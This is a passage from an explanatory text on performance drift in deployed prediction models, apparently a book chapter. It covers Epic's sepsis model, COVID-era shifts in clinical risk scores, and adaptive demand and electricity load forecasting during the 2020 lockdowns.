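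The results from Mass General Brigham fit this explanation. Under the Sepsis-3 definition, the AUROC was 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department, 0.92 among those sent home from it, and 0.89 for all encounters together. The model can easily rank people with minor injuries below patients with sepsis, so including emergency visits that did not lead to admission can raise the AUROC considerably.

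### Mainly a change of place and definition

The first version performed poorly mainly because the hospitals and the definition of sepsis were different, and there is much less evidence that the model got worse over time. The nine hospitals ran it during the same years and got very different results. In Michigan the AUROC was 0.63 in the study that ended in October 2019 and 0.62 in the one that continued to December 2020, though the two studies overlap. In Colorado the model was already performing below Epic's range in 2017, about two years after its training data ended.

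Some performance drift is still possible. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now* mentions an analysis by the news site STAT that found a significant drop in the model's predictive value over time. The number of alerts also surged in the spring of 2020. To measure drift properly, researchers would need to follow one hospital for years, using the same sepsis definition and score cutoff throughout.

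The scores gave the people reading them no sign that the model was failing, whether the cause was place or time. A score of 7 looked the same at a hospital where the AUROC was 0.54 as at one where it was 0.72. Leakage probably made the failure harder to notice, because an alert that follows a doctor's own suspicion will seem correct to that doctor.

A hospital can test a model before relying on it by running it silently. The software calculates and stores scores for real patients without showing them to anyone, and analysts later compare the scores with the outcomes. Dutta and colleagues did this before their hospitals decided whether to use the second version. Silent running also prevents alerts from influencing the outcomes. An alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, which researchers use to help identify Sepsis-3, so a live model can make the patients it flags more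 likely to be counted as having sepsis. Patel and colleagues recommend silent testing as a minimum, followed by continued monitoring. Health systems still commonly install sepsis tools without testing them locally, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026).

### A second version, tuned to each site

Epic released a second version in November 2022. It adds up the outputs of many decision trees, and Epic trained it using the Sepsis-3 definition of sepsis instead of billing codes. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, the company said that doctors from leading healthcare organisations had helped it choose that definition. A hospital can retrain the model on its own past patients, and Epic recommends using at least 35,000 encounters.

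Wong and colleagues tested the Epic sepsis model on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had tuned it to their own patients. To compare the sites, they set each site's score threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUROC before doctors' first order | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
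| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Encounters with sepsis in the test | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |
| Median warning before sepsis criteria | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |

The model ranked patients best at MetroHealth, but its positive predictive value was lower there than in Oregon because sepsis was much rarer among MetroHealth's patients. The thresholds differ so much that no hospital could safely copy another's. A threshold of 37, which suits Emory, would miss far more cases in Michigan.

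The first version ran in the background on the same patients, with an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84 and a positive predictive value of 7% to 14%. The second version beat it at every site and every threshold. The 0.84 is surprisingly high for a model that had scored 0.63 in Michigan, probably because the new study included emergency visits. For the same reason, it would be wrong to credit the new model with the whole improvement from 0.63 to 0.92. The comparison on the same patients is fairer, but it may still favour the second version a little. Only that version's alerts reached doctors and could influence whom they treated, which Wong and colleagues acknowledge could have inflated its accuracy, although sepsis rates did not change after the switch.

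Leakage appears to be a much smaller problem. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the AUROC fell by at most 0.03. Under Sepsis-3, Dutta and colleagues saw no drop when they counted only scores from before antibiotics or blood cultures, but the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first lactate order. As researchers apply Sepsis-3 to records, only patients who eventually got cultures and antibiotics can count as cases, so tests that use it cannot show whether the model finds people whom doctors never suspected.

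The tests also leave out some patients whom doctors did treat. Scores from the first hour are unreliable if there is no blood count yet, and Epic advises hospitals to ignore them. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without a blood count. In Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases, so the threshold that caught 60% of the remaining cases caught about 42% of the total.

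### Counting patients or counting alerts

Most of these figures count each patient once, but a nurse has to deal with each alert. Wong and colleagues estimate that staff would need to evaluate 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who develops sepsis in the next 12 hours.

Tuttle and colleagues tested the second version of the model, without local tuning, on 31,951 hospitalisations at three hospitals near Boston and compared the two ways of counting. The AUROC was 0.86 when counted by patient, with six false alarms for each true one. Counting by patient uses the highest score in the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis, and the highest score of the whole stay for the others. Half of the stays without sepsis lasted less than five hours, which left little time for a false alarm.

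For each hour of each stay, the researchers then took the highest score from the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight. The average AUROC was 0.62, with 24 false alarms for each true one. When they simulated muting alerts for eight hours after each one, as many hospitals do to reduce interruptions, the AUROC fell to 0.53. An early false alarm can mute the alert that would have come just before the sepsis.

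Others have found better results for individual predictions. Dutta and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.84 over eight hours, and Wong and colleagues report 0.75 to 0.85 over twelve hours. Both used tuned models, which may explain some of the difference, but the method may explain more. Tuttle and colleagues compared patients at the same hour of their stay, whereas pooling predictions from every hour raises the AUROC of a model that gives higher scores early in the stay, when sepsis is most common.

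It is unclear how much local tuning helps. Tuttle and colleagues' untuned model had an AUROC of 0.86 by patient, within the range of 0.82 to 0.92 for their four tuned models. Wong and colleagues had no untuned version to compare with theirs.

### The pooled analysis and the hospitals that have not switched

Patel and colleagues combined 22 external validations of Epic's predictive models, covering more than 2.3 million patients. The pooled AUROC for the first sepsis model was 0.65, and its whole margin of error, 0.61 to 0.70, was below Epic's range. The evidence is narrower than it looks, because nine of the 11 test sites belong to one network and the other two come from the overlapping Michigan studies.

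Epic's models for readmission and for end-of-life care also fell short of the company's figures. Its deterioration index, which predicts transfer to intensive care or death, nearly matched them, with a pooled AUROC of 0.79 against 0.80 in Epic's own tests. A model can therefore keep its accuracy in new hospitals, but the developer's figure alone does not show which models will.

An Epic spokesperson told TechTarget in *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* that most of the studies concerned first-generation models. The spokesperson said that the current sepsis model has local tuning built in and that the four-site study had independently validated it. Epic also said it already advised customers to validate and customise its models locally.

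That is a fair description of the second version, but many hospitals were still using the first. Harris Health, which runs the two Houston hospitals, switched on the first version in December 2022, a month after Epic released the second and a year and a half after the Michigan study. In May 2025, Epic counted 125 organisations on the first version and 78 on the second. By August, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second, and more than 100 organisations were still on the first.

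## Hospital models in the COVID-19 pandemic

In the spring of 2020, hospitals cancelled planned operations, moved clinic appointments to video and admitted patients with a disease that was in no model's training data. The Epic sepsis model sent far more alerts, while a model for cancer patients flagged fewer of the people who later died. Researchers measured the cancer model's accuracy before and after the change, but they counted only alerts for the sepsis model.

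### More sepsis alerts from fewer patients

The University of Michigan reported that the first version of the sepsis model, which its hospital was using, had ranked patients poorly there even before the pandemic. In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the hospital paused the model's alerts because nurses said there were too many. Karandeep Singh, who had helped test the model and headed the hospital's committee on clinical AI, said the number had felt "untenable" to them (Piatek, in *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*).

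The rise also occurred outside Michigan. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted alerts in four health systems from November 2019 to April 2020. They aligned the hospitals by the week of the first COVID-19 case, used a threshold of 6 at all of them and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

| Week | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
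|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before the first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| One week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| Two weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Five weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Daily alerts rose by 43% from three weeks before the first case to three weeks after it, while the number of patients fell by 35%. A bigger share of patients generally set off alerts at larger hospitals, but the share varied among smaller ones.

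Cancelled operations explain part of the rise in that share. Most people who come in for planned surgery are not very ill, so cancelling their operations reduces the number of patients much more than the number of alerts. This seems to have happened in the first week after the first case, when the hospitals had 1,237 fewer patients and almost the same number of alerts. But cancellations cannot add alerts, and even if none of the 3,525 patients missing by the third week would have set one off, the share would have reached only 14%. The additional 410 alerts a day must have come from patients who were new or sicker, or whom the model now scored differently.

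In a 2021 letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Finlayson and colleagues call the Michigan alerts "spurious" and write that the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. That would be concept drift, which the virus also caused at the invented hospital.

The alerts may also have been right, because severe COVID-19 is an infection that can make organs fail and is therefore arguably a cause of sepsis. Wong and colleagues note that more than a quarter of the COVID-19 patients in hospital during the first wave went to intensive care or died, and a sepsis model should give such patients high scores.

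Singh is an author of both papers, and the later one is more cautious. It says that dataset shift could have caused the extra alerts, but it also notes that the remaining patients were sicker on average and that the study did not evaluate accuracy. To decide between the two explanations, researchers would need to know the model's positive predictive value before and during the first wave, and to specify whether organ failure caused by a virus counts as sepsis. Many of the new alerts were probably correct if it does, but many were probably false if only bacterial sepsis counts.

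Michigan had a good reason to pause the alerts in either case. Hospitals had built their sepsis procedures around bacterial infection, as Wong and colleagues point out, so a nurse who followed up a correct alert about a COVID-19 patient might have had nothing useful to do. The evidence that the model became less accurate is much weaker than its reputation suggests. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) uses the extra alerts as an example of the harm performance drift can do, but the study it cites measured only the alerts, not the model's accuracy.

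### Missing blood tests that looked like good health

The University of Pennsylvania's cancer clinics had the opposite problem. Since January 2019, a model there had estimated, before each visit, the patient's chance of dying within 180 days. If the estimate was above 10%, the system prompted the doctor to discuss the patient's wishes for end-of-life care. The model adds up the outputs of many decision trees, and its inputs include age, other illnesses and laboratory results from the previous 180 days.

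In a 2022 preprint, *Performance Drift in a Mortality Prediction Algorithm during the SARS-CoV-2 Pandemic*, Parikh, Zhang and colleagues examined 237,336 visits to 18 clinics. They compared the 14 months before the pandemic with the second half of 2020, leaving out March to May because habits were still changing.

| | January 2019 to February 2020 | June to December 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Visits with no recent laboratory tests | 17.7% | 24.1% |
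| Average score without recent tests | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Average score with recent tests | 16% | 14% |
| Average score, all visits | 13.2% | 11.0% |
| Visits scored as high-risk | 35.0% | 28.2% |
| Visits followed by death within 180 days | 7.4% | 6.4% |
| False negative rate, using each patient's first visit | 41.0% | 57.5% |
| False negative rate, using a random visit | 28.5% | 40.2% |

A patient with no recent tests got an average score about a tenth as high as a patient with recent tests. That is normally reasonable, because doctors order fewer blood tests for people who are doing well. In 2020, people also skipped tests because of stay-at-home orders or fear of infection. Parikh and colleagues estimated from patients' ages, illnesses and other details that 81% of visits in the later period should have had recent tests, but only 76% did. The model couldn't distinguish a patient who didn't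 need a blood test from one who was afraid to get one, so it gave both a very low risk.

The missing tests account for roughly two fifths of the fall in scores. If scores for patients with tests had stayed the same, the larger share of visits without tests would have lowered the average from 13.2% to about 12.3%. The rest of the fall came from lower scores among patients with tests, perhaps because their records also contained fewer results or because they were healthier. The preprint gives the scores of patients without tests but not how many of them died, so it doesn't directly confirm that a missing test had become a worse sign than before.

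The preprint names video appointments, which went from almost none to 26% of visits, as another cause of the drift, but the evidence for this is weak. In the preprint's text, video visits in the later period had a slightly lower average score than in-person visits (10.3% against 11.2%), but in its chart caption they had a slightly higher one (12% against 11%). Video visits probably mattered mainly because patients who stay at home do not have blood drawn at the clinic.

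The rise in the false negative rate from 41.0% to 57.5% may also overstate the damage. Parikh and colleagues calculated it from patients seen in only one of the two periods, so the later group excluded everyone the clinics had seen in the 14 months before the pandemic. New patients have thin records, and the model seems to do worse on those, since it missed fewer deaths in both periods when the researchers picked a random visit instead of the first. Part of the rise could come from comparing a mix of old and new patients with a group of mostly new ones.

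### What changed between the preprint and the journal

The journal version, *Performance drift in a mortality prediction algorithm among patients with cancer* (2022), came out nearly nine months later. It keeps the main finding, a "substantial and sustained" decline in how well the model identified high-risk patients. Its summary adds that calibration and overall discrimination did not decline markedly. The summary says only that fewer laboratory tests may have contributed, and does not mention video visits. The two versions differ somewhat on how long the problem lasted, since the preprint says scores had begun to return to normal towards the end of 2020.

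The claim about calibration fits the preprint's own figures. Before the pandemic, the average score was 1.8 times the actual death rate. In the later period it was 1.7 times the death rate. The model overestimated risk on average in both periods, and by slightly less in the second, because deaths had fallen along with the scores. (The researchers warn that they may have missed some deaths in late 2020. If so, the true death rate fell by less than this.)

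A model can miss many more deaths while its AUROC hardly changes. As with the tumour model ADNEX, lowering every score in proportion leaves the AUROC unchanged, but it can push patients below the 10% threshold for a prompt. Suppose a clinic has 1,000 patients, 100 of whom will die within six months, and a change in record-keeping lowers every score by a fifth.

| Old score | New score | Patients who die | Patients who survive |
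|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 24% | 50 | 100 |
| 12% | 9.6% | 30 | 250 |
| 4% | 3.2% | 20 | 550 |

The AUROC is still 0.76, but the middle group now falls below the threshold. The model used to flag 80 of the 100 people who would die and now flags 50, so the false negative rate has risen from 20% to 50%. False alarms have also fallen, from 350 to 100, so a busy doctor might mistake the change for an improvement.

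Scores at Penn fell unevenly. Patients who skipped their tests dropped far down the ranking, which lowers the AUROC. But the share of visits without tests rose by only about six percentage points, so the change did not affect most patients. The AUROC averages over every pair of a patient who died and one who survived, so many patients near the 10% threshold can cross it without changing that average much.

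### The veterans' risk score and a rarer outcome

The US Veterans Health Administration uses a model called the Care Assessment Needs score to estimate, every week, the chance that each of more than five million veterans will go into hospital or die within 90 days. Ravi Parikh, who worked on both the Penn research and the study of this model, says in HMP Global Learning Network's *Ensuring Accuracy in Clinical AI* that staff use the scores to choose patients for extra support and to plan services. The model is a logistic regression, and the software turns its probabilities into ranks from 0 to 99. Several offices treat a rank of 90 or more as high-risk.

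Kolla and colleagues analysed 27.8 million observations of 7.2 million veterans. They took each veteran's last score of each year from 2016 to 2020 and checked what happened to the veteran over the next 90 days. The positive predictive value fell from 18.3% to 14.3%, which meant about 18,000 more false alarms in 2020 than in 2016. No measure changed significantly between the 2016 and 2018 scores. The AUROC stayed stable throughout.

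The yearly counts make it possible to see where the fall came from.

| Scores from the end of | Average predicted risk | Veterans with the outcome | Positive predictive value | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3.7% | 3.76% | 18.3% | 52% |
| 2017 | 3.8% | 3.88% | 18.7% | 52% |
| 2018 | 3.9% | 3.89% | 18.4% | 53% |
| 2019 | 3.9% | 3.13% | 15.7% | 50% |
| 2020 | 3.7% | 2.97% | 14.3% | 52% |

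A threshold set by rank flags a tenth of veterans every year, however healthy they are overall. The model kept flagging about half of the people who would go into hospital or die, but there were 21% fewer such people in the last year than in the first. That drop alone would have reduced the positive predictive value by 21%, from 18.3% to about 14.5%. The actual figure was 14.3%, so label shift explains nearly all of the decline. As in the hypothetical hospital where sepsis halved, the model ranked patients about as well as before, but its predicted risks became too high.

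Kolla and colleagues also suspected that changes in the inputs had caused the drift. Nineteen inputs had shifted markedly by the end of 2020. Most were measures of health service use, such as office visits, telephone consultations and days in hospital, and the rest were laboratory results and vital signs. The researchers retrained the model on the 2016 data without the suspect inputs, leaving out one type at a time and then all of them. The drift did not shrink on any measure. This result is more consistent with a fall in the base rate than with the changed inputs as the cause.

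It is less clear that the pandemic caused the whole decline. The largest single-year drop, from 18.4% to 15.7%, appears in the scores from the end of December 2019, whose 90-day window closed in late March 2020. The outcome was 20% rarer than the year before, but American hospitals had emptied for only about the last two weeks of that window, or 15% of it. Even if no veteran had gone into hospital or died in those two weeks, the fall would not have been that large. A milder winter or a change in how the system recorded admissions might account for some of it. The study's pre-pandemic period ends with the 2018 scores and its pandemic period starts with the 2019 scores, so this drop falls between the two. Most of the decline had already happened by the 2019 scores.

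False alarms also affected a measure that managers use to judge the quality of care, the share of high-risk veterans who get a palliative care visit. That share barely changed, from 2.9% for 2018 to 2.8% for 2020. But among the high-risk veterans who got a visit, the share who neither went into hospital nor died in the 90 days rose from 61% to 69%. A manager would have seen a steady figure even though the group had become healthier. Parikh says in the interview that palliative care can help people who are not about to die, so those visits weren't necessarily wasted.

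### Surgical deaths in Munich

Two studies from a university hospital in Munich show that a small fall in AUROC can hide a larger decline in performance when the outcome is rare. The researchers trained models on past operations to predict which patients would die, using only what staff knew before surgery, but did not test them in actual use.

Andonov, Ulm and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms*, used data from 107,468 pre-pandemic patients, of whom 0.8% died. On patients from the first wave, in April and May 2020, the AUROC of their tree-based model fell from 0.951 to 0.914, which still looks excellent. The area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average positive predictive value as the threshold moves from strict to lenient, fell by about half, from 0.144 to 0.074. At the fixed threshold, the model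 wrongly flagged 10.6% of survivors, up from 7.3%. Because 99 in 100 patients survive, that means about 236 false alarms in the first wave, instead of the 163 expected at the earlier rate.

In *Susceptibility of AutoML mortality prediction algorithms to model drift*, Kagerbauer, Ulm and colleagues (2024) asked whether better training could have prevented this. They trained 269 models of several kinds on data from operations up to the end of 2019. Average AUROC fell from 0.92 on patients from January to March 2020 to 0.87 on those from April and May, and the area under the precision-recall curve fell from 0.22 to 0.07. They tried giving less weight to older records, training only on the last six months of 2019, and putting all numerical inputs on a common scale, but none of these prevented the fall.

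The death rate was about 1% in both test periods, so unlike in the veterans' case, a change in the base rate cannot be the cause. Patients in the first wave were a little older than before, and more of them were emergencies. The models also used staff decisions as inputs, such as orders for blood and consultations with specialists before surgery, and both had become more common. If doctors had grown more careful with every patient, their caution would have raised the predicted risk even for patients who were no sicker, the reverse of the error caused by missing tests at Penn. This is a guess, because neither study isolates the effect of these inputs.

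Both studies used the same 2,251 first-wave patients, of whom only 22 died. The agreement of 269 models is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, because if those 22 deaths were unusual, they would have skewed all the models.

Andonov and colleagues also conclude that hospitals should not retrain too early. When they added first-wave patients to the training data, the new models did worse on the patients who came next. The retrained tree-based model had an AUROC of 0.907 on those patients, compared with 0.931 for the version trained only on older data. For the neural network, the figures were 0.747 and 0.907. This experiment is poor evidence for the advice, though the advice is sensible if a change may soon reverse. First-wave patients made up only 2% of the new training data, which seems too few to lower performance that much. The retrained neural network was also worse on held-back patients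 from its own training period (0.877 against 0.942), so it may have been a poor model. By the second wave, the two tree-based versions performed about equally well.

### Models that held up

Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, found no collapse in performance at two other German hospitals, one a community hospital and the other a centre for heart disease and diabetes. At each hospital they trained models for delirium, sepsis and acute kidney injury on older records, then tested them on each later year up to 2021. Each model's AUROC differed by at most 0.014 between its best and worst years, and alerts did not surge when the pandemic began.

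The sepsis model at the community hospital still raised more alerts, flagging 11.9% of hospital stays in 2018 and 17.2% in 2021, although sepsis was equally common in both years, at 1.7% of stays. False alarms must have risen by about half, while the AUROC fell only from 0.963 to 0.956. The 45% increase in alerts is close to that in the American hospitals, but it took three years and began before COVID-19. The researchers think staff were probably recording more observations about each patient, which made patients look sicker to the model, just as missing data had made them look healthier at Penn. But records also grew at the heart centre, where the sepsis model kept flagging about 12.8% of stays, so longer records do not always have this effect.

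Calibration was most stable for kidney injury. It shifted for sepsis and delirium at the community hospital, and slightly for sepsis at the heart centre. The researchers identified kidney injury from laboratory values, but sepsis and delirium from discharge codes, and they suspect that coding habits had changed. If so, part of the apparent drift came from changes in how diagnoses were recorded, not changes in the patients. They also weighed the benefit of catching cases against the harm of false alarms, and found no significant difference between years at the thresholds that doctors would use.

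These results are only partly reassuring. The researchers scored each patient at the end of the stay, when the record is fullest and prediction is easiest, and they tested the models on old records, not in live use on wards. Most of the researchers also worked for Dedalus HealthCare, which developed the models.

A model may be more stable if its inputs do not depend on how often a patient sees a doctor. *Stage Migration, Treatment Patterns, and Machine Learning-Based Prediction of 12-Month Mortality* (2026) tests a model that predicts death within a year of a lung cancer diagnosis. It uses only facts known on the day of diagnosis, so a blood test skipped later could not affect its score. On later patients from the COVID-19 era, it had an AUROC of 0.84 and stayed well calibrated without adjustment. But the model came from a national cancer registry, not a working clinic, and nobody has run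 it alongside the Penn model on the same patients.

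## Demand forecasts during the 2020 lockdowns: groceries, electricity and deliveries

The lockdowns of 2020 suddenly changed what people bought and when they used electricity. At Instacart, an American grocery delivery company, a measure of how many ordered items its workers found in stores fell from 93% to 61%. In France, the average error of a standard electricity forecast more than tripled. These forecasters could start fixing their models almost at once because they saw their errors within hours or days, whereas a company that forecasts house prices may wait months for a sale to check its forecast against.

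### From past demand to an automatic decision

A grocer's forecast of bread sales usually starts from sales over the past few weeks and adjusts them for the day of the week, holidays, promotions and the weather. Software then turns the forecast into an order. If a shop expects to sell 100 loaves before the next delivery, wants 15 spare and has 20 left, it orders 95. The spare loaves cover ordinary forecasting errors, so they run out when errors become much larger. Selling out also distorts the data, because the shop records 115 sales even if 200 customers wanted a loaf, and the next forecast starts from 115.

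Electricity forecasts use similar inputs: recent load (demand on the grid), the day of the week, the time of year and the temperature. Grid operators use the forecasts to decide a day ahead which power plants to run. Supply has to match demand at every moment, so a forecast that is far too low forces operators to start more plants at short notice. A forecast that is too high wastes money. In *Power forecasters struggle to find grid's 'new normal'* (Tomich, 2020), J.T. Smith of MISO, which runs the grid from the Gulf Coast to Canada, explains that operators must compensate the owners of plants they called on and did not need. The cost is then shared across the region.

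### Empty shelves at Instacart

Instacart's customers order through an app, and workers called shoppers collect the items from ordinary stores. The company does not own the stock, so it uses a model to estimate the chance that a shopper will find each item in each store. Shoppers mark every item "found" or "not found", and engineers train the model on those marks. If an item's estimated chance is low, the app suggests that the customer choose a replacement.

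Before the pandemic, the model used data from the previous 30 days, according to Instacart's *Building an Essential Service During a Pandemic*, an interview with the company's technology chief. This works if this week's shelves resemble last month's. Suppose shoppers had found toilet paper 95% of the time for 27 days and then, after a rush of stockpiling, 20% of the time for three days. The 30-day average would still be 87.5%, while a seven-day average would be 63% and a three-day average would be 20%. The real model is more elaborate than an average, but old records delay its response to change in the same way.

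*How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic* (Vanian, 2020) reports that engineers realized the model needed retraining when the found-item figure began to fall in mid-March. Each shopping trip produced new outcomes, so there was almost no label delay.

The engineers limited the model to more recent data. Vanian reports a window of up to ten days, while Instacart describes windows of one week and even three days. The engineers also began recalculating the scores every hour (previously every three hours according to Vanian, or every two according to Instacart) and more than doubled the number of products scored. Instacart's machine learning director told Vanian there was a trade-off between the volume of data and its freshness. With a three-day window, the model may have plenty of records for milk but almost none for an unusual spice.

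By 9 June the measure had recovered to about 85%. The shorter window probably helped, but shops had also had time to restock, and the measure depends on which items the app offers as well as on prediction accuracy. For example, if customers order 100 items and shoppers find 61, the rate is 61%. If the app had hidden 30 of the missing items, customers would have ordered 70 and shoppers would still have found 61, raising the rate to 87% with the same stock. Hiding items indiscriminately can also raise the rate, but it prevents customers from ordering some items that are in stock.

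Instacart discusses this trade-off in a later post, *How Instacart's Item Availability Evolved Over the Pandemic*. Its models responded slowly to abrupt changes because they needed many new observations, and in the meantime the old threshold for showing an item no longer suited the scores. Engineers made the thresholds adjustable by retailer, location and type of product, so staff could change them in a crisis without training a new model. They also began to use shoppers' latest marks in real time. The redesign was also useful after the lockdowns, because cancelled orders rose again, on a smaller scale, during floods in New York and a shortage of baby formula.

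Like a card-fraud model, an availability model can block the data that would correct its mistakes. Once the app hides an item, nobody orders it, so no shopper reports that it is back in stock. Instacart later added a button that lets customers request an item that is running low, which should produce some of the missing reports.

### Delivery capacity and 20% growth a day

Instacart used a chain of models to forecast orders, estimate how many its shoppers could handle and assign each order to a shopper. Its technology chief said that long queues outside stores and changing opening hours had thrown the whole chain "out of whack". Orders were 500% above the previous year's, and the average basket had grown by more than 35% in a month.

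Throughout March the company was preparing its systems for growth of 20% a day. At that rate demand multiplies by 3.6 in a week, so a forecast that repeated the figure from a week earlier would be 72% too low, and one that repeated the previous day's figure would still be 17% too low each day the growth lasted.

Instacart responded by recalculating its capacity model every two minutes, twice as often as before. Frequent updates suit capacity estimates, which depend on the number of shoppers at work and how fast they shop. For example, 50 shoppers who each complete 1.2 orders an hour can handle 60 orders an hour, but only 40 if queues slow them to 0.8 each. This calculation still holds in a pandemic, and the model already used current shopping speeds, so it mainly required fresh inputs. Forecasting how many people will order is harder because it depends on habits that had changed. Instacart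 published no error figures for either kind of model, so it is unclear how much the more frequent updates improved deliveries.

### Electricity forecasts before, during and after lockdown

The figures for electricity are better because operators meter demand continuously. The usual measure of forecast accuracy is the average size of the error as a percentage of actual load. If the load is 100, forecasts of 95 and 105 both have an error of 5%.

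PJM runs the grid for 65 million people in 13 American states and Washington, D.C. In January 2020 its demand forecasts were off by an average of 1.44% across all hours, according to Chen (2020), in *System Operations Report*. In March and the first week of April, its mid-morning forecasts of the next day's demand were off by an average of about 3%. The other figures below come from later issues of the same report, by Monzon (2020), Chen (2020), Monzon (2021), Chen (2021) and Smith and Kimmel (2026).

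| PJM's average error | All hours | Peak hours |
|---|---|---|
| January 2020 | 1.44% | 1.17% |
| June 2020 | 2.64% | 2.80% |
| September 2020 | 2.04% | 1.97% |
| March 2021 | 1.54% | 1.28% |
| April 2021 | 1.58% | 1.47% |
| May 2021 | 1.20% | 1.37% |
| May 2026 | 1.34% | 1.48% |

The error was back to about its January 2020 level by the following spring. Some of the rise from January to June may be seasonal, since air conditioning makes summer load depend heavily on the weather. PJM's staff had also corrected these forecasts, so the errors reflect the combined performance of people and models.

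Wang and Wang (2021), in *Improving Load Forecast in Energy Markets During COVID-19*, tested forecasts made without such help. They trained three kinds of neural network on New York's electricity load and weather from 2017 until the state's stay-at-home order of 22 March 2020. The networks' errors, between 2.8% and 3.2% in ordinary times, averaged between 4.5% and 5.3% over the ten weeks after the order and exceeded 10% on some days.

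López, Valero and Senabre (2025) found in *Impact of COVID-19 lockdown in short-term load forecasting* that accuracy also fell significantly in Spain when restrictions began. Great Britain was an exception. *Impact of the COVID-19 Lockdown on the Electricity System of Great Britain* (2021) compares the first week of lockdown with a week at the start of March. Average demand was 24% lower, yet the day-ahead forecast was more accurate, possibly because demand had become smoother over the day. The final forecast, made 75 minutes ahead, was, if anything, slightly less accurate, perhaps because wind and solar power supplied a larger share of the smaller total. One week is too short to establish that lockdown made forecasting easier, but demand can evidently change a lot without causing large forecast errors.

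### Why yesterday's load was not enough

Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020) ran the most detailed experiment, reported in *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*. They tested a generalised additive model, the kind of model that the French electricity company EDF relies on most. It fits a separate curve or weight for each input and adds up the results. They trained it on data from January 2012 to August 2019 and did not update it after that. Its error was 1.39% up to mid-March 2020, 4.83% in the first month of lockdown and 3.12% from then until 7 June.

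This model went wrong because it gave fixed weights to the load of the day before and of the week before. A common explanation is that such models rely on the calendar and the weather, which a lockdown does not change, but this model also used recent load.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows the effect:

forecast = 20 + 0.5 × yesterday's load + 0.3 × last week's load

The 20 stands for everything the model infers from the calendar and the weather. If load is normally 100, the forecast is 20 + 50 + 30 = 100, which is correct. Now a lockdown cuts load to 85 and keeps it there.

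| | Forecast | Actual load | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First day | 100 | 85 | 17.6% |
| Second day | 92.5 | 85 | 8.8% |
| After a week | 88 | 85 | 3.5% |

Using recent load removes most of the error within a week, but 3 points remain because the fixed 20 reflects demand before the lockdowns. A model that used only the calendar and the weather would keep forecasting 100, while one that used only recent load would catch up completely. But the second model would do badly in normal times because it could not anticipate a cold day. Obst and colleagues tested a forecast based only on recent load, and its error was 4.10% even before the lockdown.

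The weights on recent load were out of date too. Monday's forecast relied partly on Sunday's load, so the model had learned to adjust it upward for the working week. During lockdown every day's load looked much like a Saturday's, and this adjustment was too large. When Obst and colleagues let the model adapt to lockdown data, nearly all the change was in the weights on recent load. The weights for working days fell, Monday's most of all, and Saturday's rose because Fridays were no longer busy.

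### Models that adjust their own weights

Obst and colleagues tested several ways of updating the model as new load figures arrived. The table gives the average error for some of them.

| Method | September 2019 to mid-March 2020 | 16 March to 15 April | 16 April to 7 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 1.39% | 4.83% | 3.12% |
| Frozen model, corrected for its recent errors | 1.34% | 4.28% | 2.65% |
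| Kalman filter, normal speed | 1.26% | 3.66% | 1.89% |
| Kalman filter, told of a break on 16 March | – | 2.73% | 1.62% |
| Fine-tuned on French lockdown data | – | 2.78% | 1.80% |
| Adjusted using Italian data only | – | 4.11% | 6.09% |
| Every day treated as a Saturday | 8.33% | 6.09% | 8.40% |
| Weighted blend of the methods | 1.28% | 2.54% | 1.49% |

A Kalman filter keeps the model's curves but puts an adjustable multiplier on each. After every new load figure, it moves the multipliers by a fraction of the error. With a single multiplier and a suitable choice of units, that fraction is *P*/(*P* + *σ*²), where *P* is the uncertainty about the multiplier and *σ*² is the ordinary noise in the load. After years of stable data, *P* is small. If it is a twentieth of *σ*², the filter corrects only about 5% of the error each day. If load then drops 15% below the forecast, the first update moves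 the multiplier from 1 to 0.993, when it should be 0.85.

On the first day of lockdown, Obst and colleagues sharply raised the filter's uncertainty. If *P* equals *σ*², the filter corrects half of the error in one day, and the multiplier drops to 0.925. A version of the filter that assumed constant multipliers had an error of 4.81% in the first month, hardly better than the frozen model. Adding the increase in uncertainty to that version reduced its error to 2.79%.

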